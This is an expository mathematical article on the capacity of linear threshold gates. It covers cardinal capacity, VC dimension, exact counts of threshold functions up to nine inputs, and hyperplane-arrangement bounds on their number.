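# Cardinal capacity and VC dimension of linear threshold gates

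## The linear threshold gate and two measures of its capacity

A linear threshold gate has n inputs, a real-valued weight for each input, and one threshold. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The gate is one of the oldest mathematical models of a neuron, and many neural networks consist of similar units.

The capacity of a linear threshold gate, roughly how much it can learn or hold, has two standard measures. The cardinal capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions the gate can compute as its weights vary. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs the gate can label in every possible way. For a gate with n binary inputs, the cardinal capacity is about n² bits and the VC dimension is n + 1.

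The linear threshold gate began as a logical model of the neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron as all-or-none. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time, unless any inhibitory synapse is active. This let them treat each neuron's activity as a true or false proposition and a network as a formula. They assumed that a network's structure does not change with time, so they handled learning by substituting an equivalent imaginary network whose connections and thresholds stay fixed.

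*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) made learning central. Its units fire when the algebraic sum of excitatory and inhibitory impulses equals or exceeds a threshold, and activity changes how strongly a unit acts on the units after it. In a debate about memory, Rosenblatt sided with the view that the brain keeps no coded pictures of what it has seen and that whatever it retains is in the connections. It is then natural to ask how much the connections can hold.

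### What one gate can compute

Write an input as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is 0 or 1. There are 2^n such vectors. They are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the set of all of them is the Boolean cube. With weights w₁, …, wₙ and threshold θ, the gate computes

f(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

A threshold function is any function from the Boolean cube to {0, 1} that a linear threshold gate computes for some choice of weights and threshold. T_n is the number of threshold functions of n inputs.

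A gate can compute several familiar functions with equal weights. If every weight is 1, the gate outputs 1 exactly when at least θ inputs are 1. It therefore computes AND when θ = n, OR when θ = 1, and majority when n is odd and θ = (n + 1)/2. A single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. Unequal weights give some inputs more influence than others. For example, weights 2, 1, 1 with threshold 3 give "x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃".

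A linear threshold gate cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computed it.

- The inputs 10 and 01 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ; the input 00 must give 0, so θ > 0.
- Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the input 11 gives 1, where XOR requires 0.

The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that no linear threshold gate computes the complement of XOR. Nor can a gate compute parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of the n inputs are 1. When all but two inputs are held at 0, parity becomes XOR, so a gate that computed parity would also compute XOR on the remaining two inputs.

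Two inputs allow 2⁴ = 16 functions, and the other 14 are all threshold functions. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) lists them: the two constants, the four functions that copy or negate one input, and the eight ANDs and ORs of two inputs with or without negations. *Polynomial Threshold Functions, Hyperplane Arrangements, and Random Tensors* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) gets the same count by drawing lines across a square. A line can miss the square, cut off one of its four corners, or separate one of the two pairs of opposite sides. That makes seven ways to split the corners, and each split gives two functions, depending on which side gets the 1s.

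There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, and the fraction of them that are threshold functions approaches zero as n grows. Threshold functions are therefore much less common for large n than the two-input case suggests.

### Weights as points, inputs as hyperplanes

The gate's formula describes how the output depends on the input for fixed weights, but most proofs about threshold functions fix an input and consider all possible weights.

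A setting is a list of n + 1 real numbers, the n weights and the threshold, so it is a point in (n + 1)-dimensional space. For a fixed input x, the settings whose weighted sum exactly equals the threshold form a hyperplane through the origin (a flat set one dimension smaller than the space, such as a plane in three dimensions). The gate outputs 1 for x on one side of the hyperplane and 0 on the other. Different inputs have different hyperplanes, so the Boolean cube gives 2^n of them. The connected pieces of the weight space that remain when all these hyperplanes are removed are called regions.

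Regions and threshold functions match one to one. The output for each input depends on which side of that input's hyperplane a setting lies, so all settings in a region compute the same function, and different regions give different functions because at least one hyperplane separates them. Settings that lie exactly on a hyperplane add no new functions, because lowering the threshold slightly moves them into a region without changing any output. T_n is therefore the number of regions. Anthony describes this view of weights as classical in threshold logic.

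For two inputs, the space has three dimensions, with coordinates w₁, w₂ and θ. The inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11 give the planes θ = 0, w₁ = θ, w₂ = θ and w₁ + w₂ = θ, which divide the space into 14 regions. Each region corresponds to one of the 16 possible combinations of sides of the four planes. The combinations for XOR and its complement have no region, and the proof above shows that no point satisfies all four inequalities that XOR requires.

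A gate with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and θ = 1.5 computes AND. If w₁ increases, the function stays the same until w₁ reaches 1.5. The setting then crosses the plane of the input 10, the output for that input flips from 0 to 1, and the gate computes the function x₁. Increasing w₁ further has no effect. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change the function either, so every region is a cone that extends from the origin to infinity.

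An even smaller case has the threshold fixed at 0, so that only two weights remain, and three points in the plane, no two of them on a common line through the origin. Baldi and Vershynin draw the three corresponding lines in the plane of weights. These lines pass through the origin and divide the plane into six regions, so this restricted gate produces six of the eight possible labellings of the three points.

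### Cardinal capacity

Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *Neuronal Capacity*, define the capacity of a finite class of functions as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in it. In *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2019), they call this measure "cardinal capacity" to distinguish it from a full description of which functions a network can compute. The cardinal capacity of one gate is log₂ T_n. With two inputs, it is log₂ 14, or about 3.81 bits, compared with 4 bits for the class of all sixteen functions. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, credits Baldi and Vershynin with the first explicit formulation of this measure, though mathematicians had been estimating T_n since the early 1960s.

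The capacity log₂ T_n is measured in bits because it is the message length needed to specify one threshold function when all are equally likely. (If T_n is not a power of two, it is the average length per function in a long sequence of them.) Baldi and Vershynin treat training as communication of information from the training data to the weights. After training, an observer who can only choose inputs and see outputs can learn which function the gate computes and nothing else. So training cannot have stored more than log₂ T_n bits that affect the gate's behaviour.

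This limit holds even if the weights have infinite precision. Although a real-valued weight could in principle store unlimited information in its digits, Baldi and Vershynin count only information that affects the gate's outputs. Changing the digits has no effect on the outputs as long as the weights stay inside the same region. The total of about n² bits averages to about n bits for each of the n weights, however finely the hardware can represent them.

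The cardinal capacity is an upper bound on the average number of bits needed to identify the function that training produces. The average reaches this bound only when all the functions are equally likely, and it may be well below the bound if a training procedure arrives at some functions much more often than others. These bits identify the function the gate computes, but the training examples cannot necessarily be recovered from it.

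### Dichotomies, shattering and the VC dimension

Cardinal capacity concerns the gate's behaviour on the whole cube at once, and the VC dimension its behaviour on small sets of inputs. Three points in the plane are enough to illustrate the VC dimension.

A dichotomy of a set is one way to label its members with 0s and 1s, so the three points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have 2³ = 8 dichotomies. Gates with two inputs can produce all eight. A line that misses the triangle formed by the points gives them all the same label, which accounts for two dichotomies. A line that cuts off one corner gives that corner one label and the other two points the opposite label. This accounts for the other six, since there are three corners and two ways to assign the labels. A class of functions shatters a set if it produces every dichotomy of the set, so two-input gates shatter these three points.

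Adding the fourth corner of the square, (1, 1), gives a set that the gate cannot shatter, because one of its sixteen dichotomies is XOR. Every other set of four points in the plane also has a labelling that no line can separate.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set that it shatters. For the two-input gate it is 3. For a gate with n inputs it is n + 1, since the gate shatters the set containing the all-zero input vector and the n input vectors with a single 1, and it shatters no set of n + 2 input vectors.

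The VC dimension depends on the best choice of points, but the gate must be able to produce every labelling of them. Three points on a line have only six achievable dichotomies, because no gate can give the middle point a label different from both its neighbours. This does not lower the VC dimension, since one shattered set of size three is enough. The labellings required for that set include ones that would never arise in a real problem. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the VC dimension a measure of "worst-case expressiveness", which describes the requirement on the labels but not the choice of points.

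The growth function describes a class both below and above its VC dimension. For each m, it gives the largest number of dichotomies that the class produces on any set of m inputs. For a two-input gate whose inputs may be any points in the plane, the first values are as follows.

| Number of inputs, m | All dichotomies, 2^m | Growth function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
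| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |

With binary inputs the list stops at m = 4, because the square has only four corners. The last entry is 14, which is T₂. For every n, when m = 2^n, the inputs are the whole cube, each dichotomy is a complete Boolean function, and the growth function equals T_n. So both measures of capacity come from the growth function. The VC dimension is the largest m at which it equals 2^m, and the cardinal capacity is the logarithm of its final value.

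### Learning from a training set

A training set is a finite list of inputs with their correct labels. We usually assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a source, which is a probability distribution over inputs, and that a fixed target function labels them. The generalisation error of a learned function is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same source. In weight space, each training example rules out all the settings on the wrong side of one hyperplane, and a learner that fits the whole training set ends at one of the remaining settings.

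Suppose the target is AND on two inputs and the training set has two examples, 00 with label 0 and 11 with label 1. Four of the 14 threshold functions fit both examples: AND, OR, x₁ and x₂. The two labels therefore provide log₂(14/4) ≈ 1.81 of the log₂ 14 ≈ 3.81 bits needed to identify the target. Suppose the learner chooses OR. If the source produces all four inputs equally often, the generalisation error is 1/2, because OR disagrees with AND on two of them. If the source produces only 00 and 11, the generalisation error is 0, even though the gate computes the wrong function. Predicting well can therefore take less information than identifying the target.

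For a gate with two inputs, the cardinal capacity of 3.81 bits is close to the VC dimension of 3, but the gap widens quickly as n grows. For 100 inputs, Xie's formula gives a cardinal capacity of about 9,476 bits, while the VC dimension is 101.

Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d different functions, so the VC dimension cannot exceed the cardinal capacity. In the other direction, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives a short proof of an upper bound on log₂ T_n from the VC dimension of n + 1. That bound is of order n², so the small VC dimension does not rule out a cardinal capacity of about n².

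The two measures suggest different numbers of training examples for the gate. A label carries at most one bit, so if the labels alone must supply the 9,476 bits that select a function, a gate with 100 inputs needs at least 9,476 examples. *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2021) treats training as a communication channel, with VC dimension at the data end and cardinal capacity at the weights end. However, its bound on the generalisation error of a gate that has fitted K examples perfectly is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to K, and does not include cardinal capacity. By that bound, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to n, whereas the count of bits suggests n².

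## Exact counts from exhaustive enumeration

Mathematicians know T_n exactly for up to nine inputs. The values below come from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). T_n includes functions of fewer than n variables because a gate can ignore an input by giving it weight 0. With no inputs, the weighted sum is 0 and the threshold alone determines the output, so the only two functions are the constants 0 and 1.

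| n | T_n | log₂ T_n (bits) | n² | Share of all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 3.81 | 4 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 104 | 6.70 | 9 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 1,882 | 10.88 | 16 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 94,572 | 16.53 | 25 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 15,028,134 | 23.84 | 36 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 7 | 8,378,070,864 | 32.96 | 49 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 8 | 17,561,539,552,946 | 44.00 | 64 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |
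| 9 | 144,130,531,453,121,108 | 57.00 | 81 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |

A gate with nine inputs has a cardinal capacity of 57.0002 bits, well below the 81 bits given by the n² estimate. This is about 6.3 bits per weight, compared with the estimate's 9. The n² estimate describes large gates and is a poor approximation for gates small enough to enumerate.

The last column shows how quickly threshold functions become rare. With three inputs, about two in five Boolean functions are threshold functions. With five inputs, one in 45,000 is. Going from eight inputs to nine increases log₂ T_n by 13 and the base-2 logarithm of the number of all Boolean functions by 256.

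### Symmetry classes

Testing every Boolean function separately is practical only for very small n, because there are about 4.3 billion functions of five inputs and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of six. Enumerations therefore rely on three operations that turn a threshold function into another threshold function.

- Permuting the inputs: the weights move with them.
- Negating an input, which replaces xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ: since wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = wᵢ − wᵢxᵢ, the new gate has weight −wᵢ and threshold θ − wᵢ.
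- Negating the output: reversing the signs of all the weights and of the threshold swaps the two sides of the hyperplane, once a slightly lower threshold has moved any input off it.

Two functions are in the same symmetry class if some combination of these operations turns one into the other. Either all members of a class are threshold functions or none are, so testing one member is enough. There are n! permutations, 2^n choices of which inputs to negate and two choices for the output, so a class has at most 2^(n+1) · n! members. For eight inputs the maximum is 20,643,840.

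Grouping threshold functions that differ only by negating inputs, permuting them or negating the output (NPN equivalence) leaves far fewer cases to enumerate. OEIS's *NPN-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* gives 6 classes for three inputs, 15 for four, 63 for five, 567 for six, 14,755 for seven and 1,366,318 for eight. The classes for eight inputs contain 17.6 trillion functions in total.

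Many classes are smaller than the maximum because different operations can give the same function. Enumeration therefore requires calculating the size of each class before adding up the sizes. This is easy to do by hand for three inputs.

| Representative | Weights | Threshold | Functions in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 6 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 24 |
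| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 16 |
| x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 48 |
| majority | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | | 104 |

The class of x₁ has six members because there are three inputs to copy, each with or without negation. Negating the output adds no members, since it has the same effect as negating the input. For x₁ AND x₂, there are three pairs of inputs, four ways to negate the members of each pair, and two choices for the output (negating it turns ANDs into ORs), so the class has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 members. The AND of all three inputs has one set of inputs, eight ways to negate them, and the same two choices for the output, so its class has 8 × 2 = 16 members.

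The class of x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) has 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 members, because any of the three inputs can take the place of x₁, the inputs can be negated in eight ways, and the output can be negated or not. The class of majority has eight members, one for each way of negating the inputs, because permuting the inputs leaves majority unchanged and negating its output is the same as negating all three inputs. The other 152 Boolean functions of three inputs, including parity, are not threshold functions.

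Grouping the functions by how many inputs they use gives the same total. If a threshold function depends on xᵢ, switching xᵢ on can move the output in only one direction, which the sign of wᵢ determines. Negating xᵢ reverses the direction and so always produces a different function. Threshold functions that depend on exactly k given inputs therefore fall into groups of exactly 2^k under input negation. If N_k is the number of such groups, then

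T_n = Σ C(n, k) · 2^k · N_k, summed over k from 0 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n inputs. OEIS's *Number of N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of exactly n variables* gives 2, 1, 2 and 9 for N₀ to N₃. The formula then gives T₃ = 2 + 6 + 24 + 72 = 104.

This formula also provides a check on T₉, the largest value in the table. Subtracting the functions that ignore at least one input leaves 143,972,777,957,019,648. This number must be a multiple of 2⁹ = 512, and it is. A wrong total would have about a 1 in 512 chance of passing.

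### Testing a candidate

The test looks for weights and a threshold θ that make the weighted sum at least θ for every input vector with label 1 and at most θ − 1 for every vector with label 0. Requiring a gap of 1 excludes no threshold function, because scaling up the weights and threshold widens any smaller gap to 1. These conditions are 2^n linear inequalities in n + 1 unknowns, and linear programming either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

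Combining the inequalities into a contradiction proves that no suitable weights and threshold exist, as in the argument about XOR. For example, the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) gives 1 on the inputs 1100 and 0011, so adding their weighted sums shows that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≥ 2θ. It gives 0 on 1010 and 0101, so the same total must also be less than 2θ, which is impossible.

Symmetry also makes each test smaller. Every symmetry class of threshold functions has a member with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0, so only gates of this form need to be searched. In such a gate, switching on an input or moving a 1 to an earlier position never lowers the weighted sum. These two moves partially order the input vectors, and each test needs to check only the minimal vectors with label 1 and the maximal vectors with label 0.

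For x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), the lowest vector with label 1 is 101, and the highest with label 0 are 100 and 011. Eight inequalities shrink to three, apart from the ordering of the weights:

- w₁ + w₃ ≥ θ
- w₁ ≤ θ − 1
- w₂ + w₃ ≤ θ − 1

The first two constraints give w₃ ≥ 1, so w₂ ≥ 1, and the third then gives θ ≥ 3. Weights 2, 1, 1 with threshold 3 satisfy all the constraints.

Kurz (2011), in *On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games*, used this form of the test. In a weighted voting game, a proposal passes if the total weight of its supporters reaches a quota, so each game is a threshold function with non-negative weights. Kurz built the list of lowest winning vectors one vector at a time and ran a linear program on each partial list. If the linear program had no solution, Kurz skipped every game whose list extended that partial list. Each linear program started from the solution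 of the previous one, since most of the inequalities were the same.

Kurz's candidates were the games in which the voters can be ranked by influence. With up to five voters, every candidate is a weighted game. With six, 1,111 of 1,171 candidates are weighted, and with nine, only 993,061,482 of 284,432,730,174, or about one in 286. These figures leave out the two constant functions and count a game separately from its output negation, so they are higher than the class counts given earlier. The enumeration also gives weights, and integer weights of at most 110 are enough for every weighted game with nine voters.

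### From six inputs to nine

The enumerations began in the early 1960s with *Majority decision functions of up to six variables* (Muroga, Toda and Kondo, 1962). Winder (1965) extended them to seven inputs with a table of 2,470 representative functions. The table has far fewer entries than the 14,755 classes for seven inputs because Winder used a classification by Goto and Takahasi that treats the threshold as one more weight.

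The classification uses self-dual functions, whose output flips whenever all the inputs flip. Every function f of n inputs extends to exactly one self-dual function of n + 1 inputs that agrees with f when the extra input is 1. The extension is a threshold function exactly when f is, so T_n is also the number of self-dual threshold functions of n + 1 inputs. For n = 2, the self-dual functions in the three-input table are the six in the class of x₁ and the eight in the class of majority, and 6 + 8 = 14 = T₂. Fixing one input of majority at 0 gives AND, and fixing it at 1 gives OR. The extra input can swap places with any other input, so previously separate classes merge.

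Winder generated the candidates directly as self-dual functions of eight inputs, ran a linear program on each, and sorted the results by their Chow parameters. A function's Chow parameters are the number of input vectors with label 1 and, for each input, the number of those vectors in which that input is 1. No two threshold functions share Chow parameters, so anyone with the table could check whether a function of up to seven inputs is a threshold function by looking it up.

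Muroga, Tsuboi and Baugh published the enumeration for eight inputs in 1970. Several people contributed to the count for nine inputs. OEIS's *Number of NP-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* names a 2008 thesis by Tautenhahn as the first to document the number of nine-input classes under permuting and negating inputs. According to Kurz, Tautenhahn's approach took about four months of computation, compared with eight days for the newer program.

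Computing T₉ requires the size of each class, not just the number of classes. The OEIS entry credits the value of T₉ to Minfeng Wang, with the date 27 June 2010. Its link to a master's thesis by Gruzling (2007) on separating the vertices of a hypercube has the same date.

Published counts have sometimes been wrong, so they are worth recounting by an unrelated method. Kurz mentions that Bart de Keijzer's 2009 thesis gave incorrect totals for six to eight voters because of a programming error, which de Keijzer later fixed. In 2023 Alastair King corrected a value in the OEIS sequence *Number of N-equivalence classes of self-dual threshold functions of n or fewer*.

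### Counting regions without listing functions

Brysiewicz, Eble and Kühne (2021), in *Computing characteristic polynomials of hyperplane arrangements with symmetries*, made such a recount for up to eight inputs. Their program counts the regions of weight space without testing individual functions. It relies on the fact that adding a hyperplane to an existing set increases the number of regions by the number of pieces into which the other hyperplanes divide the new one, because each piece cuts one region in two.

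For example, two inputs give four planes. The first three, θ = 0, w₁ = θ and w₂ = θ, make eight regions. They meet the fourth, w₁ + w₂ = θ, in three lines through the origin. These lines divide the fourth plane into six pieces, so adding it brings the total to 8 + 6 = 14 regions.

For eight inputs there are 256 hyperplanes in nine dimensions, and removing them one by one creates a huge number of smaller problems. Many of these are equivalent, because the set of hyperplanes has (n + 1)! · 2^n symmetries, about 93 million for n = 8. Brysiewicz and colleagues merged equivalent problems as they arose. The count took 33 seconds for seven inputs and just over eight hours for eight on a single processor thread. Their totals for seven and eight inputs match those from the 1960s and 1970. They stopped at eight, so they did not confirm the total for nine inputs.

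### Ten inputs and the growth of T_n

Nobody appears to have computed T₁₀. The OEIS entry ends at nine inputs and is tagged as needing more terms, and Kurz left ten voters to future research. Kurz's program took two minutes for eight voters and eight days for nine, more than 5,000 times as long. If the time grew by the same factor again, ten voters would take over a century on the same computer, although the work could be split among many machines.

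One more exact value would probably not show how T_n grows. The ratio of log₂ T_n to n² falls from 0.95 at two inputs to 0.66 at five, then rises slowly to 0.70 at nine. From these figures alone, the ratio could keep rising to 1 or level off well below it. Someone judging by the exact counts could also wrongly reject the asymptotic formula that Xie proved. It is about 21 times too large at seven inputs and 85 times too large at nine, although its relative error tends to zero as n grows.

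## Why a gate has at most 2^(n²) functions

T_n is known exactly only for n up to 9, but a geometric argument gives an upper limit for every n. Each of the 2^n input vectors defines a hyperplane through the origin in (n + 1)-dimensional weight space, and T_n is the number of regions these hyperplanes make. T_n therefore cannot exceed the largest number of regions that any 2^n hyperplanes through the origin can make in n + 1 dimensions.

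### Adding hyperplanes one at a time

Let r(m, D) be the number of regions that m hyperplanes through the origin divide D-dimensional space into when they are in general position. General position here means that any D or fewer of the directions perpendicular to them are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others).

As in the recount by Brysiewicz and colleagues, a new hyperplane adds as many regions as the number of pieces into which the old ones divide it. Suppose m − 1 hyperplanes are in place and one more arrives. The new hyperplane has D − 1 dimensions, and each old one meets it in a flat set one dimension smaller still. These m − 1 intersections all pass through the origin and are again in general position, so they divide the new hyperplane into r(m − 1, D − 1) pieces. Therefore

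r(m, D) = r(m − 1, D) + r(m − 1, D − 1).

A single hyperplane makes two regions in any number of dimensions, so r(1, D) = 2. In one dimension, the only hyperplane through the origin is the origin itself, which splits the line in two however many times it is repeated, so r(m, 1) = 2. The recursion determines all other values from these.

| Hyperplanes, m | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
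| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the left of that one. The column for D = 3 begins with the growth function of the two-input gate, which has three adjustable numbers.

The general solution is

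r(m, D) = 2 [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, D − 1)].

The formula gives 2 when m = 1 and when D = 1, as it should. It also satisfies the recursion, because Pascal's rule splits each C(m − 1, k) into C(m − 2, k) + C(m − 2, k − 1). The first terms add up to r(m − 1, D) and the second to r(m − 1, D − 1). When m ≤ D, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient, so r(m, D) = 2^m and each new hyperplane doubles the number of regions. After that, r(m, D) grows more slowly, as a polynomial in m of degree D − 1.

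### The same count from the side of the inputs

Ludwig Schläfli proved the formula in the nineteenth century as a fact about dividing space. In the early 1960s several people applied it to threshold functions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits Cameron, Joseph, Winder, and, jointly, Perkins, Whitmore and Willis, who all used variants of Schläfli's proof. Cover added a new proof, and the result is now usually called Cover's function-counting theorem, after the journal paper that followed in 1965.

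Cover's proof adds inputs instead of hyperplanes. Take a dichotomy of m − 1 inputs that the gate can produce, and add one more input. The gate can always give the new input at least one label. It can give it either label exactly when some hyperplane separates the old inputs correctly and passes through the new one, because a slight shift then puts the new input on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one of the D adjustable numbers, so both labels are possible for r(m − 1, D − 1) of the old dichotomies. Each of these produces two dichotomies of the larger set and each of the others produces one, which gives the same recursion.

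The corners of the square are a small example. The gate can label 00, 10 and 01 in all eight ways. In six of these, 11 can take either label. In the other two, 10 and 01 share a label that 00 does not have, and 11 must share it too, because otherwise the function would be XOR or its complement, which a threshold gate cannot compute. The gate therefore has 8 + 6 = 14 functions.

Dividing r(m, D) by 2^m gives the probability that a gate can reproduce random labels. This probability is the usual starting point for measuring how much a gate can memorise.

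### From regions to n² bits

The hyperplanes of the Boolean cube are not in general position once n reaches 3. The formula still holds as an upper bound, because intersections that coincide or line up can only reduce the number of pieces in a new hyperplane. The equals sign in the recursion then becomes "at most". With m = 2^n and D = n + 1,

T_n ≤ 2 [C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n)].

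To turn this into bits, Baldi and Vershynin use a standard inequality. For n no larger than N, the sum of C(N, k) for k from 0 to n is at most (eN/n)^n, where e ≈ 2.718. To prove it, multiply each term by (N/n)^(n−k), which is at least 1. The enlarged sum is at most (N/n)^n · (1 + n/N)^N by the binomial theorem, and the second factor is at most e^n. Putting N = 2^n gives

log₂ T_n ≤ 1 + n log₂(e · 2^n / n) = n² + 1 − n log₂(n/e).

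When n = 4, the last term is about 2.2, which more than cancels the 1, and it grows with n. So the cardinal capacity is at most n² bits for every n ≥ 4. The bound also holds for two and three inputs, where the exact counts, 14 and 104, are below 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁹ = 512. It fails only for one input, where there are four threshold functions but 2^(n²) is 2.

Nearly all of the sum comes from its last term, C(2^n − 1, n), which counts the ways to choose n input vectors out of 2^n − 1. In general position, n hyperplanes in n + 1 dimensions meet in a line through the origin. Choosing n input vectors therefore fixes the weights and threshold, up to a common factor, by requiring the weighted sum to equal the threshold on all n of them. Weight space has roughly two regions for each such choice, one for each direction along the line. The exponent is n² because it takes n² bits to specify n input vectors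 of n bits each.

The order of the n vectors makes no difference, so this description uses log₂(n!) more bits than it needs. Winder (1970), in *Threshold Logic Asymptotes*, gives a bound without this excess. A gate can label m points of the cube in fewer than 2m^n/n! ways, which gives a bound of n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits for the whole cube. With nine inputs, the bound is 63.5 bits instead of 81, and the true value is 57.0.

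### Two inputs and three inputs

For two inputs the bound is r(4, 3) = 14, which equals T₂. They are equal because the four planes are in general position, since no three corners of a square lie on a line.

For three inputs the bound is r(8, 4) = 128, but T₃ is 104. General position requires that no four corners of the cube lie in a common plane, but twelve sets of four do. Six of these sets are the corners of the faces, and the other six are the corners of the rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, each containing two opposite edges.

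Each of these twelve sets reduces the number of functions the gate can compute by two. If we shift all eight corners very slightly, so that no four of them lie on the same plane, the gate can label them in 128 ways. These include the original 104, because a small enough shift moves no corner across a plane that strictly separated the 1s from the 0s.

The other 24 come from the flat sets. Suppose that on the bottom face the shift leaves 000 and 110 a little higher than 100 and 010. A nearly horizontal plane can then separate 000, 110 and the whole top face from 100 and 010. Either side can be assigned the 1s, which gives two functions. Neither is a threshold function on the true cube, because when x₃ = 0 one of them is XOR and the other is its complement. Each of the twelve flat sets adds two functions in the same way.

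Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, use an exact formula that does this bookkeeping for any m inputs. Append a 1 to each input vector to stand for the threshold. The rank of a set of inputs is the largest number of linearly independent vectors in it. Call a set odd if its size minus its rank is an odd number. Then

number of dichotomies = 2^m − 2 × (number of odd sets).

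For the three-dimensional cube, sets of up to three corners are all independent, so none is odd. Of the 70 sets of four, the twelve flat ones have rank 3 and are odd. Every larger set has rank 4, so all 56 sets of five and all 8 sets of seven are odd, but the sets of six and eight are not. There are therefore 12 + 56 + 8 = 76 odd sets, which gives 256 − 2 · 76 = 104 functions. In general position the twelve flat sets would not be odd, leaving 64 odd sets and giving 256 − 2 · 64 = 128 functions.

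Häberle and Bölcskei also prove that any departure from general position makes the count strictly smaller than the region bound. A cube has square faces when n ≥ 3, so T_n is then below the bound. With four inputs, for example, the bound is 3,882 and the true number is 1,882.

### The capacity of a finite set of inputs

Nothing in the argument requires the inputs to fill the cube, or even to be binary. For any finite set S of input vectors, Baldi and Vershynin define the capacity of S as the base-2 logarithm of the number of dichotomies of S that the gate can produce. The capacity of the whole cube is the cardinal capacity of the gate. If S has |S| members, the region count gives

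capacity of S ≤ 1 + n log₂(e|S|/n),

which is at most n log₂|S| when n ≥ 4. A gate with 100 inputs that only ever receives a million different vectors has a capacity of at most 1,474 bits on them, compared with about 9,476 bits on the whole cube.

The capacity of S also depends on how its points are arranged. If they all lie on one line, the gate can cut the line at only one place, so it produces 2|S| dichotomies, the fewest possible for any set of real vectors of that size. In the Boolean cube no three points lie on a line, and Baldi and Vershynin prove a better lower bound, showing that every set S of binary vectors has a capacity greater than (log₂|S|)²/16 bits.

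Their proof splits S one coordinate at a time. Any two distinct binary vectors differ in some coordinate, so S splits into a larger part U, on which that coordinate has one value, and a smaller part V, on which it has the other. For any dichotomy of U that the gate can produce, a slight change in the weights gives every point of V a different weighted sum. Changing the weight of the splitting coordinate, with a matching change in the threshold, then moves the cut-off for V but not for U. As the cut-off passes the points of V one by one, it produces |V| + 1 different labellings of V. So S has at least |V| + 1 times as many dichotomies as U.

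We then split U in the same way, and keep splitting until the remaining part has at most 2^(s/2) points, where s = log₂|S|. Every split at least doubles the number of dichotomies, so the bound holds if there are s²/16 splits or more. If there are fewer, many of them must have removed large pieces for the set to shrink from 2^s points to at most 2^(s/2). Baldi and Vershynin show that at least s/4 of the pieces have 2^(s/4) points or more. Each of these adds at least s/4 bits, so together they add at least s²/16. This part of the proof needs s > 16; for smaller sets, the minimum of 2|S| dichotomies is enough.

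Baldi and Vershynin present this lower bound as new, but Winder proved a stronger one in 1970. By Winder's bound, m points of the cube have at least 4m^((log₂ m − 1)/2) dichotomies, or about (log₂ m)²/2 bits. For a million points, this gives at least 191 bits, compared with 25 from the later bound.

Even binary sets of the same size can have very different capacities. If all but k of the n inputs are fixed at 0, the gate receives 2^k different vectors and acts as a gate with k inputs, so its capacity is at most k² bits for k ≥ 2. Baldi and Vershynin construct sets of 2^k binary vectors that are spread through all n dimensions and have a capacity of order nk, close to the upper limit, when k is at least 2 log₂ n.

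### Why real-valued weights add no functions

The region count already allows the weights to be any real numbers, so greater precision cannot get around the bound. Integer weights and thresholds give all the same functions as real ones. Each region is open, so it contains a point with rational coordinates. Multiplying the weights and threshold by a common denominator then turns them into integers without changing the function.

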